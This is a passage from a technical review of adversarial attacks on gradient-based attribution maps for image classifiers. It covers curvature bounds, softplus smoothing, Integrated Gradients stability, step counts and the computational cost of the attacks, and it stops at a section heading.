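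If a perturbation isn't perpendicular to the gradient, an attacker can remove the part that lies along the gradient, which keeps the output constant to first order. This leaves 71% of the perturbation's length when the angle between the perturbation and the gradient is 45°, and over 99% when it is 84°.

To see whether a real network behaves like this, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changes the map fastest and the direction that changes the score fastest for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The calculation needs second derivatives, so they used a version of their CIFAR-10 network with softplus units, a smooth approximation of ReLU. They plot the angles in a histogram, without giving an average, and describe the two directions as orthogonal.

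Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically form an angle within about a degree of 90°, so near-orthogonality is not very surprising. The measurement suggests that the two directions are more or less unrelated, which is all an attacker needs. It is not evidence that networks have some special structure that separates them.

### The surface of constant output

Dombrowski and colleagues use geometry to explain this sensitivity. Inputs with the same output as x form a surface in input space, much as points at the same height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, as the steepest way uphill is to a contour line. An attacker who keeps the output constant has to move along the surface, and the gradient changes direction only if the surface bends.

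Principal curvatures measure how sharply the surface of constant output bends. On a sphere of radius r they all equal 1/r, so moving one centimetre along the surface turns the perpendicular by a hundredth of a radian if the radius is one metre, and by a full radian if it is one centimetre. The surface of constant output has d − 1 principal curvatures at each point, and a single large one can be enough for an attack.

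Their Theorem 1 turns this into a bound. It applies to networks whose nonlinear units are all softplus functions,

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^{βz})

which follow ReLU closely when β is large and round off its corner when β is small. The theorem concerns the normalised gradient n(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, which has length 1 and keeps only the direction. Take a point p on the surface and a small ball around it. The theorem has two further conditions: the part of the surface inside the ball must be connected, and the gradient there must have at least some minimum length κ > 0. Then for any other point p₀ on that part of the surface,

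‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · dist(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · dist(p, p₀)

Here λ_max is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value anywhere on that part, and dist is the length of the shortest path along the surface. This path can be much longer than the straight line between the two points, so two images whose pixels differ very little may still be far apart along the surface.

The proof first bounds the Hessian by β times a constant that depends on the weights. The surface's curvature is the Hessian along the surface divided by the length of the gradient, so C is that constant divided by κ. Adding up how much the gradient's direction turns along the route gives the result.

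The theorem guarantees stability only when the bound is small. Two vectors of length 1 can't differ by more than 2, so a bound above 2 is uninformative, and for a deep network the bound is likely to be enormous. Its constant is a sum of products of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices, some of them squared. For ten layers with matrices of size 3, the constant is about five billion. Ghorbani and colleagues derive a similar product and warn that such bounds are rarely tight. The bound goes to infinity as β grows and the network approaches a ReLU network. The bound is also weaker wherever the gradient is short, as it is at saturated inputs.

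The theorem identifies what would make attribution maps stable, which is why Dombrowski and colleagues propose smoothing as a defence. The evidence that real networks have sharply curved surfaces is that the attacks succeed. The theorem covers only the normalised gradient, not integrated gradients.

### A worked example with two features

Take a network with one softplus unit and a direct connection from the second feature:

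f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + softplus_β(x₁ − x₂)

For large β, this is close to the larger of the two features. Its gradient is (s, 1 − s), where s = 1/(1 + e^{−β(x₁ − x₂)}).

Let A = (1.05, 0.95) and B = (0.95, 1.05). Each feature differs by 0.1 between the two points. The function treats its features symmetrically, so the output is the same at both, 1.081 for β = 10, and a curve of constant output connects them. Moving along it from A to B swaps the two derivatives:

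| β | Gradient at A | Gradient at B | Change in the normalised gradient | Largest curvature × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| 100 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | 1.41 | 13 |

With β = 1, the swap is barely noticeable. With β = 10, the first feature is almost three times as important as the second at A, and the reverse is true at B. The last column gives the tighter of the theorem's two bounds, which is almost exact for β = 1, still informative for β = 10 and useless for β = 100, even though the network has only one nonlinear unit.

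### What is different about Integrated Gradients

IG depends on gradients along the whole path from the baseline b to x, so a perturbation affects it differently. Differentiating the IG formula with respect to feature j gives

∂IG_i/∂x_j = [i = j] ∫₀¹ ∂_i f dt + (x_i − b_i) ∫₀¹ t · ∂_i∂_j f dt

where [i = j] is 1 if i and j are the same feature and 0 otherwise, and all derivatives of f are those at the path point b + t(x − b). The first term is there because changing a feature also changes its distance from the baseline. The second contains the Hessian, as before, but averaged along the path and multiplied by t.

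The factor t appears because the baseline doesn't move, so a perturbation δ of the input shifts the point at t by only tδ. If an attacker changes a pixel by 8 grey levels, that pixel changes by 4 at the midpoint of the path and by 0.8 a tenth of the way from the baseline.

In the worked example with β = 10 and a baseline of (0, 0), moving the input from (1, 1) to A raises the first feature's gradient from 0.50 to 0.73. Its average gradient along the path from the baseline rises only to 0.62, about half as much. The IG scores still swap, from (0.65, 0.36) at A to (0.36, 0.65) at B, but the two features' scores differ less than their gradients do.

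Summing the derivative over all features i recovers the constraint that completeness imposes:

Σ_i ∂IG_i/∂x_j = ∫₀¹ (∂_j f + t · d(∂_j f)/dt) dt = ∫₀¹ d(t · ∂_j f)/dt dt = ∂_j f(x)

so the total of the IG scores changes exactly as fast as the output, and stays constant if the attacker holds the output fixed.

For smooth networks, the factor t leads to a provable limit on how fast IG scores can change. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, consider a function whose derivative for feature i never exceeds M in size and whose gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. They prove that the IG score of feature i changes by at most M + rL/2 per unit of distance, where r is the width of the feature's allowed range. M and rL/2 correspond to the two terms above, and the ½ is the average of t along the path.

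No such guarantee holds for ReLU networks. Lundstrom and colleagues show this with f = |x₁ − x₂| and a baseline of (0, 0). The inputs (1, 1.005) and (1, 0.995) both have an output of 0.005, but their IG scores are (−1, 1.005) and (1, −0.995). Both pairs of scores add up to 0.005, as completeness requires, yet each score moves by about 2. The scores would move by about as much if the inputs were a thousand times closer. A constant total constrains the individual scores only weakly, because large positive and negative scores can cancel out.

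This example depends on a kink that runs through both the baseline and the point between the two inputs, so a tiny step across it moves the whole path to the other side. If the path only crosses a kink, IG changes gradually. In the saturating network from the first section, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), moving from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.51, 0.50) changes the gradient from (1, 1) to (0, 0). The IG scores change only from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.505, 0.495), because just 1% of the path lies in the flat region.

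*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves that the IG map of the softplus network approaches that of the ReLU network as β grows, provided almost all of the path lies where the softplus networks' gradients converge to the ReLU network's. This makes it reasonable to study IG using a softplus network, which has second derivatives, but it doesn't guarantee that the two maps change equally fast under a perturbation.

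### How much protection the path gives

These results don't prove that IG is hard to attack. The guarantee for smooth networks is an upper limit, and the constants M and L are generally unknown for deep networks. The factor of one half also assumes that the network is about as curved along the path as it is at the input. If most of the curvature were near the baseline, IG would be more stable than the factor suggests, but if the path passed through a highly curved region, IG could be less stable than the gradient.

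Averaging gradients along a path might also make IG harder to attack. To change an IG map substantially, a perturbation has to push the gradients at many path points in compatible directions, and many of the changes from a random perturbation would probably cancel out. This plausibly explains why Ghorbani and colleagues found IG the hardest of their three methods to attack. But an attacker optimises the average directly, and so looks for perturbations whose effects don't cancel. The attacks in the previous section also succeeded against IG.

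Myana and colleagues compared IG with four other path-based methods and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They drew 50 random perturbations for each of 100 ImageNet images and recorded the largest change in the attribution map. IG was the least stable method on all six networks by two measures that use raw distances, but on only two networks by a third measure, which divides the change by the size of the map. The third measure is fairer because raw distances tend to be larger for methods that produce large numbers. These results don't contradict the earlier ranking, since the comparison used random perturbations and included neither the simple gradient nor DeepLIFT.

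### Whether the model or the method is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability to the network and consider both maps correct, though they accept that an unstable map is a problem for a clinician even when the diagnosis is reliable. Dombrowski and colleagues also point to the network, naming its curvature as an important cause, but their remedy changes only the explanation, not the model. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution, including adversarial manipulation, to assumptions built into the methods.

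A simple gradient map is correct by definition, but its usefulness depends on how far from the original image the gradient remains valid. The gradient describes the effect of an extremely small change. If it becomes quite different after a change too small to see, it is a poor guide to the effect of any visible edit.

An integrated gradients (IG) map is correct only relative to a baseline and a path. It accurately averages the gradients along a line of darkened images, most of which look nothing like the training data. Instability in those gradients may have little to do with how the network handles real photographs.

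If the network causes the instability, a different network should give more stable maps with the same attribution method. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour tested this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), using Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their sensitivity score, which runs from 0 to about 2, comes from an adversarial search for the largest change in the map's direction, with a penalty for changing the network's outputs.

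With ordinary training, the image classifier ResNet50 scored 0.61. Training it with a larger learning rate, which tends to produce less curved solutions, lowered the score to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 77% to 83%. The scores vary a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the ordinary network. Still, the drop is good evidence that much of the instability comes from the model, since neither the architecture nor the attribution method changed.

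The same experiments show why stability alone is a bad target. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ResNet50's ReLUs with smoother units after training, sensitivity fell to 0.00 and accuracy to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. (Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this loss by using the smoothed network only for the explanation, but then the map describes a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction.)

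If the attribution method causes the instability, changing the method should reduce it even when the network stays the same. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) replaces IG's straight path with a curved one that passes through realistic images. It finds these paths with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. On photographs of pets, the largest change in the attribution map under small perturbations fell from 0.87 with IG to 0.17 with the curved path.

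Infidelity, the error in using the map to predict how the output changes when the input changes, fell from 7.65 to 1.86. This suggests that at least some of IG's instability was not accurate information about the network, because removing accurate information should have made the maps less faithful.

Zaher and colleagues also attacked IG. With VGG-16, the structural similarity between the maps before and after the attack was 0.43 for IG and 0.87 for the curved path. That comparison favours the new method, since the attack targeted IG's straight path and not the curved one. The autoencoder also tends to remove small perturbations when it reconstructs an image, so the curved path probably doesn't account for all of the improvement.

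Both changes work, then, so the choice between blaming the model and blaming the method is partly a false one. Myana and colleagues try to separate the two contributions mathematically. They study methods that divide each change in the output along the path among the features according to weights, and they split the change in a map into two parts:

change in score i ≈ ∫₀¹ (w_i · Δf′ + Δw_i · f′) dt

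Here w_i is the weight of feature i, f′ is the rate at which the output changes along the path, and Δ marks a change caused by the perturbation. They argue that a faithful method should reflect the first part, which comes from the model's response. The second part comes from changes in the weights, and they treat it as extra instability that a method can reduce.

The split is useful for designing methods, but it doesn't settle whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. The weights depend on the gradients, so someone who blames the model can argue that the second part is accurate information too. Myana and colleagues acknowledge that this part contains what distinguishes one feature from another.

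Whether an unstable explanation is useful depends on what the user needs it for. An engineer looking for weaknesses in a network may learn something from a map that changes completely after an invisible perturbation. A doctor who uses the map to choose a biopsy site needs to know which parts of the image the diagnosis depends on, and an accurate derivative doesn't necessarily show this. In the trailer-truck example, if covering the cloud hardly changes the score for "trailer truck", the map is misleading even if every gradient in it is correct.

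## Why the attack takes many gradient steps

Each step of an explanation attack needs second derivatives of the network, because the attribution map is itself computed from gradients. In a ReLU network, these derivatives give no useful direction for changing the input, and attackers have two ways around this. Even a useful direction is reliable only for a small change, so most attacks recompute it many times.

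### Differentiating a gradient

Take the simple gradient, so that h(x) = ∇f(x), and let D be the attacker's objective, such as the total score that the top pixels have lost. By the chain rule,

∇D = H · (∂D/∂h)

Here ∂D/∂h lists how much D changes with each score. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the Hessian H has about 23 billion entries. The attacker doesn't have to write them out, because software can compute the product of H and a vector directly. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) note in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* that computing this product takes about as long as computing a gradient.

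H is zero inside each linear piece of a ReLU network, so ∇D is also zero and the attacker can't use it to find the nearest boundary.

For IG, ∇D isn't quite zero, because changing a feature also changes its distance from the baseline. But the rest of the derivative is missing. In the earlier saturating network f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with the input (1.5, 0.5) and the baseline (0, 0), the exact IG score of the first feature is x₁/(x₁ + x₂) = 0.75. The derivative of this score with respect to x₂ is −x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = −0.375, because raising x₂ makes the path reach the flat region sooner. Backpropagation through the path points gives exactly 0 for this derivative, since the gradient at each point stays the same.

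### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues both solve this by computing the attack's gradients on a smoothed copy of the network, with softplus_β in place of every ReLU. The slope of softplus is s = 1/(1 + e^{−βz}), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. Its second derivative is

softplus″_β(z) = β · s · (1 − s)

The second derivative of the smoothed activation is a bump centred on z = 0, with a height of β/4 and a width of about 3.5/β at half its height. A larger β makes the bump taller and narrower, so the smoothed network follows the original more closely but fewer units have a noticeable second derivative.

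The saturating network illustrates the trade-off. With five path points, backpropagation gives these rates of change for the first feature's IG score as x₂ increases:

| Activation | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.00 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | −0.32 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | −0.20 |
| Exact value for the ReLU network | −0.375 |

With β = 100, the bump is so narrow that none of the five path points fall on it, and the attacker does no better than with ReLU. With β = 1, the activation is so rounded that the smoothed network computes a noticeably different function from the original.

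Dombrowski and colleagues avoid choosing a single value by raising β during the attack. At step p of P,

β(p) = 10 · (100/10)^{p/P}

In their 500-step attack on IG, β rises from 10 to 100, passing 32 halfway through. Presumably the low values help the search find distant boundaries, and the high values then fit the image to something close to the real network. The benefit seems small, since they describe the results as only slightly better and the schedule as not essential. For DenseNet-121 they raised β from 30 to 300, because with smaller values the smoothed network's maps didn't resemble the original ones.

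The smoothed network only guides the search, so Dombrowski and colleagues tested every finished image on the original ReLU network, as Ghorbani and colleagues had done. Networks that already have smooth activations don't need the substitution. These include many vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

### Attributing the log-probability instead

Mehrpanah and colleagues keep the ReLUs but compute the map for the logarithm of the predicted class's probability instead of its logit. (They use the negative logarithm, which only flips the map's sign.) Softmax is smooth, so this quantity has nonzero second derivatives even in a ReLU network.

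The derivation is short. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, the matrix whose row k is the gradient of logit f_k, and let c be the predicted class. The log-probability is

log p_c = f_c − log Σ_k exp(f_k)

and its gradient is

∇ log p_c = ∇f_c − Σ_k p_k ∇f_k = Jᵀ(e_c − p)

where p is the vector of probabilities and e_c has a 1 for class c and zeros elsewhere. Inside one linear piece J is constant, so only p changes with the input. The derivative of p with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ, a standard property of softmax that also appears in *Modular Block-diagonal Curvature Approximations for Feedforward Architectures* (2019). The logits in turn change with the input at the rate J, which gives

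H = −Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

Singla and colleagues derived the same formula with the opposite sign, for the network's loss.

With two classes, the matrix of second derivatives simplifies to H = −p(1 − p) · uuᵀ, where p is the probability of the predicted class and u is the difference between the two logit gradients. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5, about 0.01 when p = 0.99 and about 0.0001 when p = 0.9999. So the second derivatives are nearly zero when the model is almost certain, as image classifiers often are.

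The map shrinks too, so this shrinkage is less of a problem than it seems. The gradient is (1 − p)u, and a perturbation δ changes it by a fraction of about p(u · δ), which doesn't vanish as p approaches 1. The more serious problem is that, with two classes, Hδ always points along u, so an attacker who stays within the linear piece can scale the map but can't change the proportions between the pixels.

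Having more classes helps the attacker. Suppose the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The map is then an equal mixture of two comparisons, each between the predicted class and one rival. If a perturbation doubles the odds of the first rival and halves those of the second, the probabilities become about 0.975, 0.02 and 0.005, and the mixture changes from 1:1 to 4:1. If the two comparisons have gradients of equal length at right angles, the map turns by 31° while the prediction barely changes.

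Singla and colleagues prove that if the remaining probability is spread evenly over a very large number of classes and shrinks towards zero, H approaches a rank-one matrix that points along the gradient, as in the two-class case. This limits how far the map can turn. They also found, using ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, that including the Hessian in an explanation made little difference when the network was confident. That agrees with the theorem, but a small Hessian would also have made little difference, whatever its direction. For real photographs, the remaining probability often belongs to a few similar classes, so the theorem probably understates how far the map can turn.

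The log-probability still gives the attacker less information than softplus does. The rank of H is at most one less than the number of classes, so for Imagenette's ten classes, H is nonzero in at most 9 independent directions out of about 150,000. H also doesn't capture the boundaries between linear pieces, where the logit gradients change. Mehrpanah and colleagues give good reasons for their approach, arguing that it makes tests simpler, easier to reproduce and closer to how people use the network. But the attack may well be weaker, and a weak attack makes attributions look more robust than they are.

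Near-certain predictions should hinder an attack on IG less than an attack on the simple gradient. IG's path usually starts at a baseline where the network's prediction is uncertain, so at least some points on the path have sizeable second derivatives.

### Why one step is rarely enough

Goodfellow and colleagues could fool a classifier with one large step. One obstacle to attacking an attribution map the same way is that the gradient's direction is valid only over a short distance. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) argue that in a ReLU network the direction of steepest increase typically holds only in "an exceedingly small neighborhood" of the input. The second derivatives that guide the attack hold over a region no larger than that.

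The two-feature network from the previous section, f = x₂ + softplus_β(x₁ − x₂), shows how large the error can be. With β = 10, moving from (1.05, 0.95) to (0.95, 1.05) lowers the first feature's derivative from 0.73 to 0.27. A straight-line prediction from the starting point gives 0.34, which is fairly close. With β = 100, the same move lowers the derivative from almost 1 to almost 0, but the straight-line prediction is a drop of only 0.001.

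The predicted sign is correct in both cases, so a sign-based step would work here. But in a deep network, thousands of units bend in different places. The direction that looks best at the start depends only on the units that are close to bending there, so it may be a poor choice once the pixels have changed by a few grey levels.

If the attacker uses Dombrowski and colleagues' loss, the term that preserves the prediction also has no effect on the first step. This second term, γ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖², is zero at the original image, and so is its gradient. It starts to push the outputs back only after the first step has changed them. The attacker therefore needs at least a second step to correct the first, and in practice many small corrections as the image changes.

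Ghorbani and colleagues' mass-centre attack has a similar problem with its main objective. The distance between the old and new centres of mass is zero at the original image, and a distance has no well-defined gradient at zero. Unless the two maps come from slightly different networks, the search needs a small initial perturbation to get a usable gradient.

The algorithm also checks the predicted label only after the last step, and a candidate is useless if its label has changed. Each step produces one candidate, so 300 steps give the attack 300 candidates to choose from, while a single step gives it only one.

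The objective isn't concave, so gradient ascent can lead to a poor local maximum or overshoot a better one. Top-k intersection can also stay at 100% while the smooth objective rises, so the attacker may need to change the attributions considerably before the intersection falls.

### Reaching the limit and searching inside it

These arguments explain why the attack needs more than one step, but not how many it needs. Ghorbani and colleagues used a step size of 0.5 and ran all their iterative attacks for 300 steps. With ε = 8, a pixel that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit after 8/0.5 = 16 steps.

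The other 284 steps, around 95% of the total, can only find a better combination of changes within the allowed range, which is 16 grey levels wide for each pixel. They can't increase the largest change to any pixel. In 300 steps, a pixel's value could move a total of 150 levels, enough to cross that range about nine times.

The attack takes 16 steps because of its step size. A step size of 8 would reach the limit in one step, and a step size of 2 would take four. Smaller steps let the attacker follow the changing direction more closely, but they require more gradient computations, and for IG each step also involves all the path points.

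### Attacks that need only one step

Ghorbani and colleagues did use a single step for a different kind of explanation. An influence function explains a prediction through the training examples instead of the pixels, by estimating how much the loss on the test image would change if a training example had more weight. The formula is

influence_i = −∇_θL(x)ᵀ v_i

where θ stands for the network's parameters, L(x) is the loss on the test image and v_i is a vector that depends only on the trained network and training example i. The researchers computed the gradient of this expression with respect to the image once, and moved every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the influence of the three most influential examples.

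The attack was tested on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers. With ε = 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five, and the influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. When random noise with ε of about 10 was added instead, the rank correlation between the influences before and after was 0.8.

One step probably worked because this problem is much closer to an ordinary adversarial attack. The researchers had trained only the last layer of the network, so ∇_θL(x) depends on the class probabilities and the earlier layers' features. Both change with the image even inside one linear piece, so the attacker gets a useful direction without softplus. One step did a lot of damage, but the researchers didn't compare it with a longer attack, which might have done more.

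In *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) attack attribution maps, including IG maps, in one step and without computing any gradient of the map. They find the class that the network ranks second for the original image, and take another image that the network confidently assigns to that class. They compute the second image's attribution map, select that image's pixels with the highest positive scores, and blend them faintly into the original image with a weight α.

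With α = 0.03, no pixel changes by more than about 8 grey levels, so this setting is roughly comparable to ε = 8. The table gives the total absolute change in the map, as a share of the original total, when the top 10% of positive features are blended in. DeepLIFT SHAP is a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several baselines.

| Network and attribution method | One-step attack | Random noise |
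|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, simple gradient | 49% | 40% |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 38% | 35% |
| Vision transformer, simple gradient | 50% | 24% |
| Vision transformer, DeepLIFT SHAP | 72% | 32% |

On the vision transformer, the attack changes the maps about twice as much as noise does. On ResNet-18 it changes them only modestly more than noise, and when Pesce and colleagues blended in just the top 1% of features, it changed the DeepLIFT SHAP maps less than noise did. One step is therefore enough to disturb a map, but the attacker can't choose what the new map looks like, and there is no sign that one step can make a dog's explanation look like a cat's.

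### How many steps an attack needs

Researchers have used very different numbers of steps. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) runs versions of both founding attacks for 10 steps. Wang and colleagues show an example with 50, and *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses 200 for an attack adapted from Ghorbani and colleagues. Dombrowski and colleagues used 500 steps for IG, 1,500 for the other five methods on VGG-16, and 4,000 for the simple gradient on AlexNet.

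Some of this variation makes sense, because matching a whole target map is harder than scrambling one and should take more steps. But the number of steps also depends on their size. Dombrowski and colleagues attacked IG with a third as many steps as they used for the simple gradient and a learning rate five times as high, and both attacks succeeded. This suggests that at least some of the 1,500 steps used for the simple gradient were chosen for convenience.

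Mehrpanah and colleagues used 10 steps of size 0.01 for gradient-based methods, within a radius of 1. If each step has a length of 0.01, the attack covers at most a tenth of the distance it is allowed. They say that the absolute scores depend on the attack's settings but the overall trends stay the same. Stable trends are enough to compare two networks, which was their aim, but not to conclude that a network with a low score is safe.

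There is little direct evidence on how success grows with the number of steps. To compare values of β, Dombrowski and colleagues plot the distance between the manipulated map and its target over about 2,000 steps, for three fixed values and for the rising schedule, but this distance isn't a success rate. A related attack in *JECA^2* (2026), which changes the prediction along with the explanation, succeeded on 82.9% of images after 60 steps and 87.2% after 100.

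Plotting the strength of attribution attacks against the number of steps would take little computation. Ghorbani and colleagues' algorithm already keeps every image it produces, so one 300-step run contains the best result after 10, 50 or 100 steps. But a 10-step attack with a step size of 0.5 can't move any pixel by more than 5 levels, so for a fair comparison researchers would have to choose the best step size separately for each number of steps.

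## What an attack on Integrated Gradients costs

Each step of an attack on the simple gradient needs first and second derivatives at one image, while an attack on Integrated Gradients needs them at every path point. With published settings, attacking Integrated Gradients takes thousands or tens of thousands of gradient computations per image.

### The cost formula

The number of gradient computations in an experiment is roughly

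cost = N × R × P × m × c

An attack on N inputs, with R restarts per input (separate runs from different starting points), P attack steps per restart and m path points per step, requires N × R × P × m path-point evaluations. Each evaluation covers all the work at one path point in one attack step. It takes as much compute as c ordinary gradient computations, where c is larger than 1 because of the second derivatives.

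Path-point evaluations are the better unit for comparing papers because c depends on the software and hardware. Restarts can help because the objective has many local maxima, but a fixed budget then allows fewer steps per run, since ten runs of 30 steps take as much computation as one run of 300. Ghorbani and colleagues start from the original image and run each attack once, so R = 1. The whole product covers one combination of attack objective, perturbation limit and network, and each further combination takes the same amount of computation again.

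### What happens in one attack step

Let x be the current image, b the baseline and z_k = b + (k/m)(x − b) the path points. One step then goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient ∇f(z_k) at each of the m path points.
2. Average the gradients to get ḡ, and multiply by x − b to get the map h.
3. Compute u = ∂D/∂h, the effect of each score on the attacker's objective. This doesn't involve the network and takes almost no time.
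4. Work back from the map to the image. With the derivative of IG from the section on curvature, the chain rule gives

   ∇D = u ⊙ ḡ + (1/m) Σ_k (k/m) · H_k v, where v = u ⊙ (x − b)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and H_k is the Hessian at z_k. Step 5 moves every pixel by α in the direction given by the sign of ∇D and clips the result.

Step 2 already provides the first term in step 4. The second term needs m Hessian-vector products, one for each path point. They all use the same vector v, but the attacker only knows v once the map is complete, so these products can't start until all m gradients are finished.

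### How large the constant is

Step 1 takes one gradient computation per path point. Singla and colleagues estimate that a Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as one more gradient, which gives c ≈ 2. If the attacker also recomputes each candidate image's map on the original ReLU network, instead of relying on the smoothed copy, c rises to about 3.

Direct measurements of c are hard to find, but training times in Wang and colleagues allow a rough check. They timed two training methods on CIFAR-10 with the same graphics processor (GPU). Both methods attack the training images before each update. One attacks the prediction with 30 gradient steps and took 0.24 hours per pass through the data. The other, by Chen and colleagues, attacks IG with 7 steps and 5 path points, and took 0.44 hours. If the attacks account for nearly all of the time, one path-point evaluation costs

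(0.44/35) / (0.24/30) ≈ 1.6 gradient computations

The true amount of work is probably somewhat higher, because a GPU can process 5 path points together but has to take the 30 steps one after another.

Mehrpanah and colleagues report a larger number for a related task, finding that training with an explicit penalty on second derivatives is about 4 times slower than ordinary training. Training must also differentiate that penalty with respect to the network's weights, which an attack doesn't change, so 4 is likely too high for an attack. The estimates below use c = 2.

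### Parallel computation and memory

Images and restarts don't depend on each other, so they can all run at the same time. The path points within a step can also run in parallel, apart from a wait for v in the middle. The steps have to run in order, because each one starts from the image the previous one produced. With unlimited hardware, a 300-step attack would take about as long as 600 successive gradient computations, whatever the values of m and N. The attack on IG would then be no slower than the attack on the simple gradient, though it would still use m times as much computation.

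Memory usually runs out well before that point. To compute a Hessian-vector product by backpropagation, the software has to keep the intermediate results of the gradient computation, known as its computation graph. For one 224 by 224 photograph, VGG-16's layer outputs are about 15 million numbers, or 60 megabytes in single precision. The backward pass produces roughly as many again, so each path point needs about 120 megabytes. Holding all the graphs at once takes around 3.6 gigabytes per image for 30 path points and 12 gigabytes for 100.

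The attacker can instead process the path points in groups. They first compute the gradients group by group, keeping only the running total, and use that total to find v. They then recompute each group's gradients, this time keeping the graphs, and multiply the group's Hessians by v before discarding the graphs. With groups of 10, memory use falls to 1.2 gigabytes. This requires one extra gradient per path point, so c rises from 2 to 3.

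Finite differences avoid the extra gradient. For a small number r,

H_k v ≈ (∇f(z_k + r·v) − ∇f(z_k)) / r

The attacker then needs only ordinary gradients at two sets of points, so c stays at 2 and no second-order graphs have to be stored. But the estimate is sensitive to the choice of r. If r is too large, the estimate averages over several bends in the network, and if it is too small, rounding errors outweigh the difference.

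Once the GPU is at full capacity, the way its memory is divided between path points and images makes little difference to the total time. Fitting more path points into memory leaves room for fewer images, and the number of path-point evaluations per second stays about the same.

### Published settings

Ghorbani and colleagues used 300 steps with 100 path points at each step, or 30,000 path-point evaluations per image. Running one attack at one perturbation limit on their 512 ImageNet photographs therefore takes 15.36 million evaluations. The same attack on the simple gradient takes 300 evaluations per image, or 153,600 in total.

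Dombrowski and colleagues used 30 path points, after checking that the attributions approximately added up to the score. In their main text they describe the attack as "a few thousand iterations of gradient descent", but in their supplement they list only 500 for IG. An attack on IG takes 15,000 path-point evaluations with 500 iterations, and would take 60,000 with 2,000. In their experiments, attacking IG took 10 times as much computation as attacking the simple gradient, rather than 30 times, because they ran a third as many iterations for IG.

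Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, train networks to have stable IG maps, then attack both the networks' predictions and their maps. Their data include photographs of flowers and German traffic signs. The table is based on the assumptions that their tests used their general setting of 50 path points, and that Dombrowski and colleagues kept 30 points when they attacked a smoothed version of IG.

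| Attack | Steps P | Path points m | Path-point evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues, IG | 300 | 100 | 30,000 |
| Dombrowski and colleagues, IG | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Dombrowski and colleagues, smoothed IG | 200 | 30 | 6,000 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, IG, flowers | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, IG, traffic signs | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Wang and colleagues, IG | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
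| Dombrowski and colleagues, simple gradient | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, simple gradient | 300 | 1 | 300 |

The most demanding attack on IG in the table takes 12 times as much computation as the least demanding, so two papers that both report "the top-k attack" may have tested their maps with very different effort. An experiment can also take a lot of computation even when each attack takes little. Wang and colleagues ran two attacks at four perturbation limits on 1,000 ImageNet images, which comes to 20 million path-point evaluations for IG alone, more than the 15.36 million above.

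Attacking a prediction takes far less computation than attacking an IG map. For flowers and traffic signs, Sarkar and colleagues used a 40-step attack on the prediction, which takes 40 gradients per image. With c = 2, their attack on the IG maps takes 10,000 gradients per flower, or 250 times as many. The extra steps account for a factor of 2.5, the second derivatives for a factor of 2, and the path points for a factor of 50. With the settings of Ghorbani and colleagues, an attack on IG takes 1,500 times as many gradients as the 40-step attack on the prediction.

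### Running times

Published running times are mostly for computing maps or training networks, not for attacking IG. *Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024), which recomputed IG and several variants on ImageNet, gives the most useful one. With 128 path points, about 35,000 images took around 9 hours per network and method on one NVIDIA V100, a GPU from 2017. That is about 138 gradients per second, or just under a second per map.

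At that speed, attacks on one image would take roughly this long:

| Attack | Gradient computations (c = 2 for maps) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, 40 steps | 40 | 0.3 seconds |
| Simple gradient, 300 steps | 600 | 4 seconds |
| IG, 50 steps and 50 path points | 5,000 | 36 seconds |
| IG, 500 steps and 30 path points | 30,000 | 3.6 minutes |
| IG, 300 steps and 100 path points | 60,000 | 7.2 minutes |

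Attacking all 512 images with the last setting would take about 62 hours. These are order-of-magnitude estimates. They may be too high, because the 9 hours are an average over ten networks, mostly larger than the SqueezeNet that Ghorbani and colleagues attacked, and over methods that include a slower variant of IG. Newer GPUs are also several times faster. But second derivatives take up memory, which forces smaller batches and can slow the attack down.

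Someone who wants to manipulate the explanation of one particular scan or loan application can easily wait seven minutes. The computing time is mainly a problem for researchers, who need results for many images, several perturbation limits and more than one network.

### Using fewer path points

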